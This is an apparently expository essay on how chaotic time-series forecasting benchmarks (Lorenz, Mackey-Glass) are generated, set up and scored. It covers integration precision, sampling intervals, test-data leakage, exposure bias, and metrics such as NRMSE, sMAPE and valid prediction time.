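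A quick check catches most of these mistakes. Gilpin (2023) describes it in *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* as a second way of computing λ. He runs two copies of a system whose starting states differ by a factor of at most 10⁻¹⁴ and stops when they are more than 10⁻⁸ apart. The logarithm of the factor by which the gap grew, divided by the elapsed time, estimates λ. The gap should grow a millionfold in about 15 time units for Lorenz and 2,000 to 2,700 for Mackey-Glass at τ = 17. If it never grows, the series is not chaotic. A single run gives only a rough value, so Gilpin averaged over at least 1,000 runs.

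### How long the computed path stays true

The values that a forecaster has to match are approximate. Double precision, the usual number format, stores about 16 significant digits, so every value has a relative error of around 10⁻¹⁶, which chaos amplifies like any other error. The Lorenz system has a largest Lyapunov exponent of 0.906, so the error grows to the size of the attractor after about ln(10¹⁶)/0.906, or 41 time units, which is fewer than 60 circuits of the attractor.

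This is the best case, in which rounding is the only source of error. The computed path departs from the exact one after about 20 time units if the integrator makes errors of 10⁻⁸, and after about 10 if it makes errors of 10⁻⁴. A series of 10,000 values at intervals of 0.05 lasts 500 time units, so nearly all of it differs from the exact solution with the same starting state.

To find where the computed solution leaves the exact path, one can run the program again with half the step and see when the two solutions separate. Following the exact path for longer requires a smaller step and more digits, with one extra decimal digit for every 2.5 time units. Covering all 500 time units would take about 200 digits, which is feasible with extended-precision arithmetic but seldom necessary for a forecasting test.

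In the Mackey-Glass system at τ = 17, rounding errors alone would take between 5,300 and 7,300 time units to reach their maximum size. The Euler step in Jaeger's recipe introduces a much larger error. This error is 0.0008 after the first 17 time units and would grow to 0.1 in less than 1,000 time units, so even his shorter series departs from the exact solution for most of its length.

A computed series can still be a fair sample of the system's behaviour, because an exact solution from a slightly different starting state often stays close to the computed path for a long time. Mathematicians call this shadowing.

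Shadowing is guaranteed when the stretching and shrinking directions stay clearly separated everywhere on the attractor. The Lorenz system does not meet this condition because its solutions pass arbitrarily close to the state of rest, so researchers have to check shadowing for each segment of a trajectory. A series computed with a very coarse integrator may have no close shadow. Potocnik's series follows a rule with a noticeably different delay, so there may be no exact solution at τ = 17 that resembles it for long.

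For most benchmarks none of this matters, because the researcher trains and tests a forecaster on the same stored series, and the task is to continue that series, whatever rule produced it. Long-term statistics are also reliable if the step is small. But it can matter in the following situations.

Rounding differences can matter when different groups generate their own copies of a series. Yik and colleagues found that Mackey-Glass series can differ between machines because of their arithmetic, so they computed the data once and made it available for download. Their 30 test series each last 20 Lyapunov times, and each starts half a Lyapunov time after the one before, so the last ends 34.5 Lyapunov times into the run. By then a rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁶ has grown to about 0.1, which is large enough to affect a score.

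Integration error also matters when a forecaster uses the true equation, whether given or recovered from data. If it solves the equation more accurately than the integrator that produced the reference series, the two solutions will diverge, and the test will count the difference as the forecaster's error. Against a reference with errors of 10⁻⁸, even a perfect solution fails after about 18 Lyapunov times. A network that lasts longer must have learned the integrator's rule, including its inaccuracies.

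### How the sampling interval sets the difficulty

A sine wave can illustrate how sampling affects either series. With 100 values per period, each value typically differs from the previous one by about 6% of the wave's standard deviation. With 15 values per period, the difference is 42%. A forecaster that extends a straight line through the last two values has a one-step error of 0.4% of the standard deviation in the first case and 17% in the second. Chaotic series also contain faster movements, which make the errors somewhat larger, but a forecaster still needs almost no knowledge of the system to achieve a tiny one-step error on a finely sampled series.

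Gilpin used these two sampling rates in his 2021 collection. He fixed the time span at ten periods for training and two for forecasting, so the finely sampled series had 1,000 training values and 200 to forecast, while the coarse series had 150 and 30. If he had instead fixed the number of training values at 1,000, the coarse training series would have covered about 67 periods and far more of the attractor.

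Finer sampling can make a free-running forecast better or worse, depending on the method. One Lyapunov time of the Lorenz system takes 110 steps at an interval of 0.01 and 11 steps at an interval of 0.1. An existing error grows by a factor of e over that time at either interval, because its growth depends on elapsed time and not on the number of steps. The finely sampled forecast has ten times as many steps that can add a new error, but each step covers a smaller change, which is easier to learn.

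The sampling interval also changes how much time a fixed number of input values covers. The last 50 values span half a period at the fine rate and more than three periods at the coarse one. Gilpin allowed for this by tuning the input length separately for each rate, from a single value to a full period. Averaged over his systems, the ranking of the methods was fairly stable across sampling rates, but the errors of the deep networks fluctuated widely. He suspected that their default designs favour certain time scales, but cautioned that testing this would require more thorough tuning.

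A horizon given only in steps is hard to interpret because papers sample the series at different intervals. At τ = 17, Jaeger's series has about 50 values per hump. Yik and colleagues take 75 values per Lyapunov time, which gives about 19 per hump. A forecast 84 steps ahead therefore covers 84 time units in Jaeger's series and about 220 in theirs.

### Aligning time scales across systems

The problem is worse when a test includes many systems, because a time unit means something different in each. Gilpin therefore measures time in periods. He compares each system's power spectrum with those of randomised copies of the series to find the significant frequencies, and takes the dominant period from the strongest one. In the 2023 version of the collection, he integrates with a step one tenth of the shortest significant time scale, then resamples the solution to 100 values per dominant period.

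His descriptions of the integration step are inconsistent. In the documentation of the 2021 collection, he bases it on the highest significant frequency, but elsewhere in both papers he refers to the smallest. He presumably means the highest, because a tenth of the slowest time scale could be too long to capture the fast movements.

Aligning systems by period does not equalize error growth over a forecast. Two circuits of the Lorenz system last about 1.3 Lyapunov times, but two humps of the Mackey-Glass series at τ = 17 last only 0.5 to 0.7, so errors can grow more in a two-period forecast of the Lorenz system. Yik and colleagues instead align their 14 Mackey-Glass series by Lyapunov time. Errors then grow equally per step, on average, but the sampling interval varies from 1.3 time units at τ = 24 to 4.2 at τ = 19, so some series look much smoother than others. Neither choice makes all systems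 equally hard to forecast, and a paper should state which one it uses.

### What to publish with the data

Papers often leave out some of the settings used to produce the series. Wringe and colleagues compared the settings in six works that use the Mackey-Glass benchmark, two of which do not report the delay. Wringe and colleagues ask authors to report the algorithm and constants, the integration step, the parts of the data used for washout, training and testing, and the number of runs. Gilpin's collection also records each system's dominant period and a starting state on the attractor.

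To regenerate a series, another researcher needs:

- the equations as coded, with every constant and the unit of time;
- the starting state or, for Mackey-Glass, the whole starting history;
- the integration method, its step or error tolerance, the software version and the number format;
- the length of the discarded stretch, the sampling interval and the variables recorded;
- any rescaling, with the numbers it used, and the points at which the training and test data begin and end.

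Yik and colleagues list a single starting value for each delay. To construct the full history from it, the reader must also know how to fill in the other values, for instance by holding the starting value constant. Their downloadable files make up for this gap.

Even a complete recipe may not reproduce the same numbers. In the Lorenz system, rounding errors grow to the size of the attractor after about 41 time units, so if a recipe discards the first 50, two machines that round differently can disagree completely by the first value they keep. It is safest to publish the series itself. If the file is too large, a paper can instead give the state at the first recorded value to full precision, so that others can start from there.

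## Setting the forecasting task: inputs, horizon and test split

To turn a stored series into a test, the researcher chooses how far ahead to forecast, what inputs to give the forecaster, and which part of the series to hold back. Depending on these choices, the same Mackey-Glass series can give a task that a polynomial does well on, or one in which a small error can grow more than 20,000-fold before the forecast ends.

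### One-step, direct and free-running forecasts

In a one-step forecast, the forecaster predicts the next value, then receives the true one before predicting again. Wringe and colleagues call such a test "driven" because the true series keeps correcting the forecaster, so mistakes cannot accumulate. The step is also usually so short that chaos barely amplifies errors. At 75 values per Lyapunov time, an existing error grows by only 1.3% in one step.

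A direct forecast predicts the value at a fixed later time in a single calculation. Sangiorgio, Dercole and Guariso (2021), in *Forecasting of noisy chaotic systems with deep neural networks*, describe a version in which a network predicts all the future steps at once, with one output for each. Each output is in effect a separate direct forecast, and nothing in the design makes successive values consistent with each other.

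A free-running forecast, which feeds each output back in as an input, can continue for as long as the researcher likes.

The logistic map, in which x is followed by 4x(1 − x), shows how direct and free-running forecasters differ in what they have to learn. Plotted against x, the value one step ahead is a parabola with one hump, the value two steps ahead has two humps, and the value ten steps ahead has 512. A direct forecaster predicting ten steps ahead has to fit all 512 humps, while a free-running one needs only the parabola and applies it ten times. However, errors in this map double at each step on average, so a small mistake in the first output is typically about 500 times as large by the tenth. Free running forecasts better if the single step is accurate enough, as it was for Lapedes and Farber on Mackey-Glass.

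### What the forecaster sees

A Lorenz forecaster needs no past values if it receives the current x, y and z. If it receives only x, delay embedding uses past values of x to make up for the missing y and z. The input is then x(t), x(t − s), x(t − 2s) and so on, with m values spaced s apart. Sangiorgio and colleagues set m using a rule that follows from Takens's theorem, which takes the smallest whole number greater than twice the attractor's dimension. This gives five values for Lorenz, whose attractor has a dimension of about 2.06, and eight for Mackey-Glass at τ = 30. The rule can give more values than necessary, since Lapedes and Farber managed with six for Mackey-Glass at the same τ.

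The rule doesn't specify the spacing, which matters if the data contain any error. Recovering z from x requires the second derivative of x, and estimating that from three values means dividing by s². With s = 0.01 and errors of up to 0.001 in each value, the estimate of z can be wrong by about 0.5 when x is 8. With s = 0.05, the same errors contribute only about 0.02. But if the spacing is too long, the oldest values are of little use for estimating the present state, because chaos has amplified their uncertainty.

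The choice of input variable also matters. The Lorenz equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, so every solution has a counterpart with the same z. A forecaster that sees only z can still predict z, but it cannot determine which spiral the system is on, however much past data it has.

In the Mackey-Glass equation, the past enters directly. Suppose the task is to predict x six time units ahead at τ = 17. Cells disappear at a rate of 0.1, so a fraction e^(−0.6), or 55%, of the present cells will still be there:

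x(t + 6) = 0.55·x(t) + surviving cells produced between t and t + 6

Production at any moment depends on the count 17 time units earlier, so the second term depends only on the curve between t − 17 and t − 11, which is already past. This is why forecasters usually receive values going back at least τ. A shorter stretch could be enough in principle, because on the attractor the recent curve contains information about the older one, but the forecaster would have to extract that information from very small differences.

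When a recurrent network receives one value at a time, the number of steps it must remember depends on both τ and the sampling interval. A delay of 17 time units spans 17 steps in Jaeger's series but only 6.5 in the *NeuroBench* series, which is sampled every 2.6 time units.

For a pretrained forecasting model, the researcher also has to choose the context length, which is how many recent values the model receives. A Lorenz context of two circuits may lie entirely on one spiral and so contain no example of motion on the other. Results for such a model therefore mean little unless the context length is reported.

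### Three Mackey-Glass conventions

Most Mackey-Glass tests follow one of three patterns, which differ greatly in difficulty. The table compares them at τ = 17. It gives ranges because there are two published Lyapunov times, 197 and 143 time units.

| Convention | Input | What the researcher scores | Horizon in Lyapunov times | Growth of a small error over the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang | Four past values | One direct forecast, 6 time units ahead | 0.03–0.04 | 3–4% |
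| Jaeger | One value at a time | The 84th value of a free-running forecast | 0.4–0.6 | 1.5- to 1.8-fold |
| *NeuroBench* | One value at a time, or a stored window | All 750 values of a free-running forecast | 10–14 | at least 22,000-fold |

The growth in the last row is theoretical, since an error stops growing once it is as large as the attractor allows.

Jyh-Shing Roger Jang used the first convention in 1993 to test ANFIS (adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system), which forecasts by blending simple formulas for overlapping ranges of inputs. MathWorks' *Chaotic Time Series Prediction* (2002), a demonstration for its MATLAB software, gives the details. The series starts from x(0) = 1.2, with x = 0 at all earlier times. Each example pairs the inputs x(t − 18), x(t − 12), x(t − 6) and x(t) with the target x(t + 6). The first 500 of the 1,000 examples, which run from t = 118 to t = 1117, are for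 training and the rest are for checking.

Lapedes and Farber had used the same four inputs and the same numbers of examples in 1987. MathWorks' help page *Predict Chaotic Time-Series Using ANFIS* still presents this task as a benchmark for research on neural networks and fuzzy models.

This setting tests whether a method can fit a smooth function of four numbers. It doesn't test memory, because the researcher has already chosen the right past values, and it doesn't test stability, because predictions are not fed back as inputs. Chaos has almost no effect on the task. The 500 training examples contain less information than 500 independent ones would, because they cover only about ten humps of the series and neighbouring examples are nearly identical.

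In the second convention, Jaeger's, the network first learns to predict the next value from a series of 3,000 or 21,000 values. For the test, it receives 1,000 true values to bring its internal state into line with the series, then runs for 84 steps on its own predictions. The researcher compares only the 84th prediction with the true value and repeats the test from other starting points. According to Wringe and colleagues, Jaeger used 20 runs at τ = 17 and 50 at τ = 30, and later studies have varied the details.

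Forecasting 84 time units ahead by feeding predictions back as inputs tests a model's memory and its stability under feedback. Lapedes and Farber's network could cover that span in 14 steps of 6, but Jaeger's needed 84 steps of 1, each of which could add an error. Over so short a horizon, a good score depends mainly on an accurate one-step rule. Wringe and colleagues call it unusual to score a single value over a number of runs. The precision of such a score depends on how many runs there are. With 20 runs and normally distributed errors, the NRMSE has a standard error of about 16% of its value, and the uncertainty is larger if a few starting points give much worse forecasts than the rest.

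**NeuroBench**, the third convention, is the most demanding. Yik and colleagues provide 14 series, one for each whole-number delay from 17 to 30. Each series lasts 20 Lyapunov times and contains 1,500 values. A forecaster trains on the first 750 values, with the true past values as input at every step, and then forecasts the other 750 using its own predictions as input. For their own results, they repeated this from 30 starting points, each half a Lyapunov time after the last, and retrained the model every time.

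The comparison covered two recurrent networks, an echo state network with 186 internal units and an LSTM (long short-term memory network) with 100 units. An LSTM uses adjustable gates to control what it keeps in memory and discards. The echo state network received one value at a time, while the LSTM also received a stored window of 50 recent values. At τ = 17, the echo state network had an sMAPE of 14.79 and the LSTM 13.37, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 200 is the worst. The echo state network used about 4,400 effective operations per step, compared with 60,300 for the LSTM. It had only 188 trained weights, compared with about 60,000 in the LSTM.

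The 30 runs provide less evidence for the 1.42-point gap than 30 independent runs would, because successive series share 97.5% of their time span. Together, the 30 test stretches cover 24.5 Lyapunov times, equivalent to fewer than two and a half separate tests of 10 Lyapunov times each.

Yik and colleagues kept the network size and other settings they had chosen at τ = 17 and retrained both networks at the other delays. Errors tended to rise with τ, and the LSTM did better at every delay above 18. The attractor's higher dimension at longer delays is a more likely cause of the rise than faster error growth, which cannot explain it because every forecast covers the same number of Lyapunov times.

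Yik and colleagues suggest that the LSTM did better because it stores a window of past values. The sampling intervals support this. One delay spans 6.5 steps at τ = 17, where they tuned both networks, but about 19 steps at τ = 25. The LSTM's 50 stored values cover at least two and a half delays in every series, while the echo state network has to retain information for up to three times as many steps as it did during tuning. But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the LSTM also did better at τ = 19, where a delay spans only 4.5 steps. The interval between values is longest in that series, at 4.2 time units, so settings chosen for an interval of 2.6 may have suited the echo state network badly.

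Fixing the length in Lyapunov times also makes the series cover different amounts of time, from 1,940 time units at τ = 24 to 6,300 at τ = 19, although each has the same number of values. The training half contains more than 50 humps at τ = 19 but fewer than 20 at τ = 24. The training data therefore cover much less of the attractor at τ = 24, and a high error there could reflect this as well as harder dynamics.

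### Why a good one-step forecaster can fail when it runs freely

Yik and colleagues trained both networks to predict the next value from true past values, then tested them with their own predictions as inputs. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias. The usual explanation is that a small mistake gives the forecaster slightly unfamiliar inputs, which lead it to make larger mistakes.

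Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting*, argue that one-step training may not determine the free-running forecast at all. They start with the best possible one-step forecaster and suppose that feeding back one of its outputs produces a window of inputs that never occurs in real data. A second forecaster that responds differently only to that window and others very close to it has the same one-step error, because no real window falls in that region, but its forecast differs at the second free-running step.

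At τ = 17 the Mackey-Glass attractor has a dimension of 2.13, so the windows of four past values that occur in the series form a thin sheet in a four-dimensional space. Almost any error moves the forecaster's window off the sheet. In the true system, deviations from the attractor die out. A learned rule may shrink or amplify them, and data from the sheet alone do not determine which. Jaeger had this problem at τ = 30 and had to add a little noise to the network's internal state during training. With less noise, the free-running network typically left the attractor after about 100 steps.

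A second problem arises when the window is too short to determine the future. Green and colleagues illustrate it with a series in which each value repeats the one three steps earlier, and a forecaster that receives only the last two values. Suppose both are 1. The next value repeats the one just before the window, which may be 1 or −1. If these are equally likely, predicting 0 minimises the expected squared error, so the next window is 0 preceded by 1. The correct next value is now 1. But the same window also occurs in the real data, where it is followed by −1, so no function of those two numbers can be right in both cases. Green and colleagues show that labelling each input as real or generated resolves the conflict.

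They also tested the idea on three series, including Mackey-Glass at τ = 17 with process noise. Their network took 20 past values as input, then ran on its own outputs for 20 steps. They compared ordinary one-step training with scheduled sampling, which gradually replaces true inputs with the network's outputs during training. On Mackey-Glass, scheduled sampling cut the mean squared error by 3% early in the forecast, 7.5% in the middle and 11% late. On hourly temperatures from an electricity transformer, it raised the error by 4 to 7%. Adding the real-or-generated label helped on the transformer series but gave mixed results on Mackey-Glass.

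These gains are modest, and results from 20-step forecasts of a noisy series are only indirect evidence about noise-free forecasts lasting several Lyapunov times. The comparison may also understate the effect of one-step training. For every method, Green and colleagues kept the version of the network with the best free-running forecasts on validation data, so even the network trained on one-step prediction benefited from a free-running check.

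Sangiorgio and colleagues report stronger support from noise-free data. In earlier experiments by Sangiorgio and Dercole on four simple chaotic maps, an LSTM trained on its own outputs ranked first every time, ahead of the same LSTM trained on true inputs. They note that high-level deep-learning libraries use true inputs by default, so many published LSTM results probably used the weaker method. Still, one-step training often works, as it did for Lapedes and Farber. If models will be used in free-running mode, it makes sense to choose between them by their free-running error.

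### How test data leak

A test measures forecasting only if the test data did not influence the forecaster. Information can leak from the test data through the split, the choice of settings, data preparation, or the pretraining data.

Sangiorgio and colleagues describe how a series becomes a table of examples, each with m past values as inputs and h future values as targets. Successive rows overlap almost entirely because the window moves by only one step. If a researcher shuffles the rows and assigns half of them to the test set, a quarter of the test rows will have both of their immediate neighbours in the training set. A method can then estimate the targets of those rows by averaging their neighbours' targets. For a sine wave with 50 values per period, this averaging gives an NRMSE of 0.008, about as good as the best 6-unit forecasts in the early Mackey-Glass comparison.

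Splitting by time avoids most of this. In the MathWorks version of Jang's task, the last training target is x(623) and the first checking target is x(624). The first checking inputs include values from the training period, but a real forecaster would have those too. Only the few examples next to the boundary have close neighbours on the other side, and leaving a gap between the two sets removes these.

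Most methods have settings that training does not determine, such as the size of a network. Sangiorgio and colleagues choose these settings on a separate validation set and use the test set only for the final score. Green and colleagues also use a validation set, splitting each series in time order into 4,000 values for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing.

Some studies do not keep tuning and test data separate. Yik and colleagues chose the settings for both networks by their average error on the same 30 series from which they report the scores at τ = 17, so those scores are somewhat optimistic. The comparison at other delays is less affected, because they did not retune the networks for it. Morra and Daley (2022), in *Using Connectome Features to Constrain Echo State Networks*, tested reservoirs wired like part of a fruit fly's brain on Mackey-Glass, Lorenz and a third chaotic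 system. For each type of network, they tried 35 combinations of two settings and chose the one with the lowest validation error. They then judged the networks by validation error too, over 30 trials.

The effect can be large when scores are noisy. If 35 settings are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations better than the settings' true performance. Giving every method the same number of attempts does not make the comparison fair, because taking the best score favors methods whose scores vary more.

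Standardising the whole series before splitting it gives the forecaster information about the mean and spread of the test data. This hardly matters with a long series, because the training and test stretches have nearly the same statistics. It matters more when the series covers only ten circuits of the Lorenz system. If the training stretch lies mostly on the spiral where x is positive, but the mean of x over the whole series is close to zero, then the test stretch must lie mostly on the spiral where x is negative.

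Derivatives and smoothing can leak future values into the inputs more directly. The usual estimate of a rate of change at time t uses the values just before and just after t. If a researcher calculates rates this way for a forecaster given only x, the last input depends on the first value the forecaster is supposed to predict. Any filter that averages over both past and future values causes the same leak.

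A pretrained forecasting model's training data may include series from the test system. The most obvious case is an exact copy of the test series. MathWorks has distributed its Mackey-Glass series as a data file since at least 2002, and the *NeuroBench* series are also available for download, so either could be in a large collection of time series from the web.

A Lorenz series computed from a new starting state will not exactly copy one in the training data, but a model may still have trained on the same system. With the standard constants, nearly every series follows the same attractor under the same rule, so a model trained on many of them can apply the rule it has already learned instead of inferring it from the context. A model trained from scratch on this task is meant to learn the rule, but if a pretrained model has already learned it, that undermines any claim that the model can forecast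 systems absent from its training data.

Changing the constants helps, provided the series remains chaotic, but a model that has seen many values of ρ may still interpolate between them. Testing on a system absent from the pretraining data gives stronger evidence, but outsiders can check that it is absent only if the developers publish a list of the data's contents.

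## Scoring the forecast: point errors, prediction time and long-term statistics

Point errors compare a forecast with the true series value by value. Valid prediction time measures how long the two agree, and long-term statistics compare their overall behavior without matching them moment by moment. The choice matters because two reasonable measures can rank the same two forecasts in opposite orders.

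### Squared errors

The mean squared error averages the squared gap between the forecast x̂ and the true value x over N values:

MSE = (1/N)·Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

Its size depends on the units. An MSE of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1, which is tiny for the Lorenz variable x, with its standard deviation of about 7.9. For Mackey-Glass at τ = 17, it is nearly half the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation σ of the true series removes the problem:

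NRMSE = √MSE / σ

Some papers report the square of the NRMSE, and others report R² = 1 − NRMSE², which can make a score look better than it is. Dercole, Sangiorgio and Schmirander (2020), in *An empirical assessment of the universality of ANNs*, kept adding training data until their networks reached a one-step R² of at least 0.9999. That threshold corresponds to an NRMSE of 0.01, about the same as the error of the 1980s methods when forecasting Mackey-Glass 6 time units ahead.

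Always forecasting the mean gives an NRMSE of 1. A free-running forecast can score worse than this even if it moves around the attractor as the real system does. Once it has diverged from the true trajectory, its values are unrelated to the true ones but have the same mean and variance, so the expected squared difference is σ² + σ², and the NRMSE is √2, or about 1.41. This is equivalent to an R² of −1. Dercole and colleagues treat an R² that levels off at −1 as a good sign, because it shows that the forecast has stayed on the attractor.

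If a forecast has the correct mean and spread and a correlation r with the truth, its MSE is 2(1 − r)σ², so it beats the flat line only when r is above 0.5. Multiplying its deviations from the mean by r lowers the MSE to (1 − r²)σ². At r = 0.5 this improves the NRMSE from 1 to 0.87, although the rescaled forecast contains no new information about the future. Training on squared error encourages this shrinkage. *Context Parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) found that the forecasts of two pretrained models trained on squared error drifted to the mean at long horizons and lost their oscillations.

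Jaeger's Mackey-Glass score applies the same formula to the 84th step alone and averages over R runs instead of over time:

NRMSE₈₄ = √[ Σⱼ (x̂ⱼ(84) − xⱼ(84))² / (R·σ²) ]

Jaeger and Haas (2004) used 100 runs in *Harnessing nonlinearity*, but a few bad runs can dominate the result. If 99 runs have an error of 0.0001σ and one has an error of 0.01σ, the NRMSE is 0.001, ten times the typical error, so it helps to publish the median as well. The score also doesn't reflect instability that appears after step 84, which occurred in some of Jaeger's networks at τ = 30.

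### Percentage errors

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error divides each error by the size of the values involved:

sMAPE = (200/N)·Σ |x̂ᵢ − xᵢ| / (|x̂ᵢ| + |xᵢ|)

Each term lies between 0 and 200, and it reaches 200 whenever the forecast and the truth have opposite signs. This makes the measure a poor one for the Lorenz variable x, which keeps crossing zero. A forecast of −0.1 when the true value is 0.1 scores 200, although the error is only 0.2 and x ranges over about 40 units. A forecast of 10 when the true value is 15 scores only 40, although the error is 25 times as large.

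In its original units, the Mackey-Glass series at τ = 17 stays between about 0.4 and 1.3, well away from zero. No forecast within that range can score above 106, and a flat line at the mean would score about 20. If Yik and colleagues scored the series in those units, their networks' scores of 13 to 15, which look low on a scale that runs to 200, are only about 5 to 7 points better than a flat line's.

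Zhang and Gilpin standardise each series to a mean of 0 before computing sMAPE, so even Mackey-Glass would cross zero. A flat forecast at the mean is then a forecast of 0, and every term equals 200. Subtracting the mean therefore raises this forecast's sMAPE from about 20 to 200, the worst possible score, but leaves its NRMSE at 1.

Standardising also reverses the ranking that squared error gives. For normally distributed values, a forecast that moves realistically but has lost track of the truth has an expected sMAPE of 144, which is better than the flat line's 200. Its NRMSE is 1.41, which is worse than the flat line's 1. Both rankings are valid, but reporting only one means choosing which kind of failure to treat as worse.

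### Averages over a long horizon

Many tests average the error over the whole forecast. If the forecast fails early, most of that average comes from errors after the failure. The table shows four hypothetical forecasts over ten Lyapunov times, assuming the error is negligible before the failure.

| Forecast | NRMSE over ten Lyapunov times |
|---|---|
| Flat line at the mean throughout | 1.00 |
| Accurate for 3, then realistic but unrelated | 1.18 |
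| Accurate for 5, then realistic but unrelated | 1.00 |
| Accurate for 3, then flat | 0.84 |

A forecast that follows the Lorenz system accurately for about seven circuits gets the same score as one that contains no information about the system's movements. The best score goes to a forecast that fails after three Lyapunov times and from then on contains no information about those movements.

In his 2023 comparison, Gilpin computed 17 measures and reported mainly sMAPE, because it is common, simple and correlated with the others. He averages the error from the start of the forecast up to each horizon, so the error curve keeps rising well after a forecast has failed. Plotting the error at each moment shows the failure more clearly.

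Averaging over a short time avoids the problem. *Rapid Time Series Prediction with a Hardware-Based Reservoir Computer* (2018) averages the squared error over a single Lyapunov time. If an error starts at δ₀ and grows exponentially, the NRMSE is about 1.8δ₀, so it mainly measures the forecast's initial accuracy and will miss an instability that appears later.

### Valid prediction time

The valid prediction time is the time at which the error of a free-running forecast first exceeds a threshold ε. Multiplying it by λ converts it to Lyapunov times.

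The formula for prediction time is worth checking before coding it from a paper, because some papers misstate it. In *Backpropagation Algorithms and Reservoir Computing in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Vlachas and colleagues (2019) divide by λ where they should multiply. *Tailored minimal reservoir computing* (2025) defines the prediction time as the largest time at which the error is below the threshold, but it should be the time at which the error first crosses the threshold. Taken literally, the paper's definition gives far too long a time, because two unrelated trajectories on the same attractor keep passing close to each other by chance.

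There is no standard threshold, and papers measure the error differently. *Hybrid Forecasting of Chaotic Processes* (Pathak, Wikner and colleagues, 2018) divides the distance between the forecast and true states by the typical size of the state. *Hybridizing Traditional and Next-Generation Reservoir Computing* (2024) uses the same formula with a higher threshold. Vlachas and colleagues, working on a larger weather model that Lorenz introduced in the 1990s, divide each variable's error by that variable's standard deviation. *Reservoir computing with large valid prediction time for the Lorenz system* (2025) uses a normalised squared error.

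Other studies check x, y and z separately and stop at the first failure. *Tailored minimal reservoir computing*, *Good and bad predictions* (2019) and *Reducing network size and improving prediction stability of reservoir computing* (2020) all do this, and the last sets each threshold at 15% of the attractor's extent. Dercole and colleagues instead find a prediction time for each variable and average them.

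The last column of the table gives each threshold in standard deviations of the Lorenz variables, which are about 7.9 for x, 9.0 for y and 8.6 for z.

| Source | Threshold as stated | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Dercole and colleagues | 10% of three standard deviations | 0.3 |
| Vlachas and colleagues | NRMSE of 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *Reservoir computing with large valid prediction time for the Lorenz system* | squared error of 0.4 | 0.63, if normalised by the variance |
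| Pathak and colleagues | 0.4 of the state's typical size | 0.75 |
| *Reducing network size and improving prediction stability of reservoir computing* | 5.8, 8.0 and 6.9 for x, y and z | 0.7–0.9 |
| *Good and bad predictions* | 5, 10 and 5 for x, y and z | 0.6–1.1 |
| *Hybridizing Traditional and Next-Generation Reservoir Computing* | 0.9 of the state's typical size | 0.9, if standardised first |
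| *Tailored minimal reservoir computing* | one standard deviation | 1.0 |

Pathak and colleagues' threshold of 0.4 is looser than Vlachas and colleagues' 0.5 because the variable z averages about 23.5, which makes the typical size of the state about 28, although its typical distance from the mean is only about 15. A threshold of 0.4 therefore allows an error of 11. On the same raw variables, the threshold of 0.9 in *Hybridizing Traditional and Next-Generation Reservoir Computing* would allow an error of 25, which is more than the typical distance of 21 between two unrelated states, so the paper presumably standardises the data first.

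The effect of the threshold follows from the formula for error growth. Setting δ₀·exp(λT) equal to ε and solving for T gives

T ≈ (1/λ)·ln(ε/δ₀)

Reducing the initial error a thousandfold therefore adds about 6.9 Lyapunov times, while doubling the threshold adds only ln 2, or about 0.7. Going from the strictest threshold in the table to the loosest adds about 1.2 Lyapunov times. That is small relative to a score of ten, but it could easily change which forecaster ranks higher when the scores are two and three.

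For Lorenz, the threshold may matter less than the formula implies. *Reservoir computing with large valid prediction time for the Lorenz system* argues that changing the threshold hardly matters, because a forecast fails when it moves to the wrong spiral and the error then passes every reasonable threshold almost at once. *Reducing network size and improving prediction stability of reservoir computing* also reports that distances quickly become much larger than the threshold once a forecast collapses. This argument depends on the two spirals, and Mackey-Glass has nothing like them. Its errors at τ = 17 also grow slowly, so the threshold probably matters about as much there as the formula implies.

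For a learned model, δ₀ has to stand for the errors of all its steps together. Suppose a network has a one-step error of 0.0001 standard deviations and takes 75 steps per Lyapunov time. If its errors are independent, they act together like a single initial error about 6 times as large. If they are all in the same direction, the factor is about 75. With a threshold of 0.5, the forecast lasts 6.7 Lyapunov times in the first case and 4.2 in the second, compared with 8.5 if only the first error counted. This is one reason one-step errors are a poor guide to valid prediction time.

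### What a Lyapunov time looks like

A score in Lyapunov times is easier to judge after converting it to cycles of the series.

| | Lorenz | Mackey-Glass, τ = 17 |
|---|---|---|
| One Lyapunov time, in time units | 1.1 | 143–197 |
| One cycle, in time units | about 0.75 | about 50 |
| Cycles in one Lyapunov time | 1.5 | 3–4 |
| Cycles in five Lyapunov times | 7 | 14–20 |

The equations support these cycle lengths. Near the centre of a Lorenz spiral, a small circuit takes 0.62 time units, and larger circuits take longer. Small oscillations of the Mackey-Glass series about x = 1 have a period of about 45 time units at τ = 17, close to the 50 or so between the humps of the full series. Seventeen steps is the length of the delay, although Jaeger and Haas describe it as roughly one "loop" of the attractor. Using it as the cycle length would roughly triple the number of cycles counted in every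 Mackey-Glass forecast.

Scores in Lyapunov times can make a forecaster look better than it is, because readers may mistake the unit for a limit on prediction. A score of five means only that the effective initial error was about 150 times smaller than the threshold, since e⁵ is 148. A method that can fit a smooth function should achieve this without much difficulty on noise-free data stored to 16 digits. On Lorenz, five Lyapunov times is also only seven circuits of the attractor.

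Measurement error makes such scores much harder to reach. With an error of 1% of the standard deviation and a threshold of 0.5, even a perfect model's forecast would stay within the threshold for about 3.9 Lyapunov times. Dercole and colleagues call forecasting noise-free series beyond three or four Lyapunov times "a theoretical exercise". In *Position*, Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) say they would be pleased with a forecast that lasted one Lyapunov time on a chaotic system, and note that the much longer times in the literature come from noise-free benchmarks.

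The choice of λ can also make a forecast look better than it is. For τ = 17, Jaeger and Haas estimated λ at 0.0059, which gives a Lyapunov time of about 170 time units, within the range in the table. Because published values differ, papers should give valid prediction times in the system's own units as well as in Lyapunov times, and state the λ they used.

### Many starting points

Because λ is only an average, a forecast's success depends on where it starts. Dercole and colleagues mapped how long their forecasts lasted from each point of the attractor. They note that forecasts can last longer from regions where the system is only mildly chaotic or where nearby trajectories converge. A single plot in which the forecast follows the true series for a long time may therefore reflect only a lucky starting point.

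Pathak and colleagues ran 640 trials for each of their learned methods and reported the median valid prediction time with the first and third quartiles. This is a good practice to follow, but the trials combine 32 random networks with the same 20 stretches of the Lorenz series, so they test how difficulty varies over the attractor from only 20 starting points.

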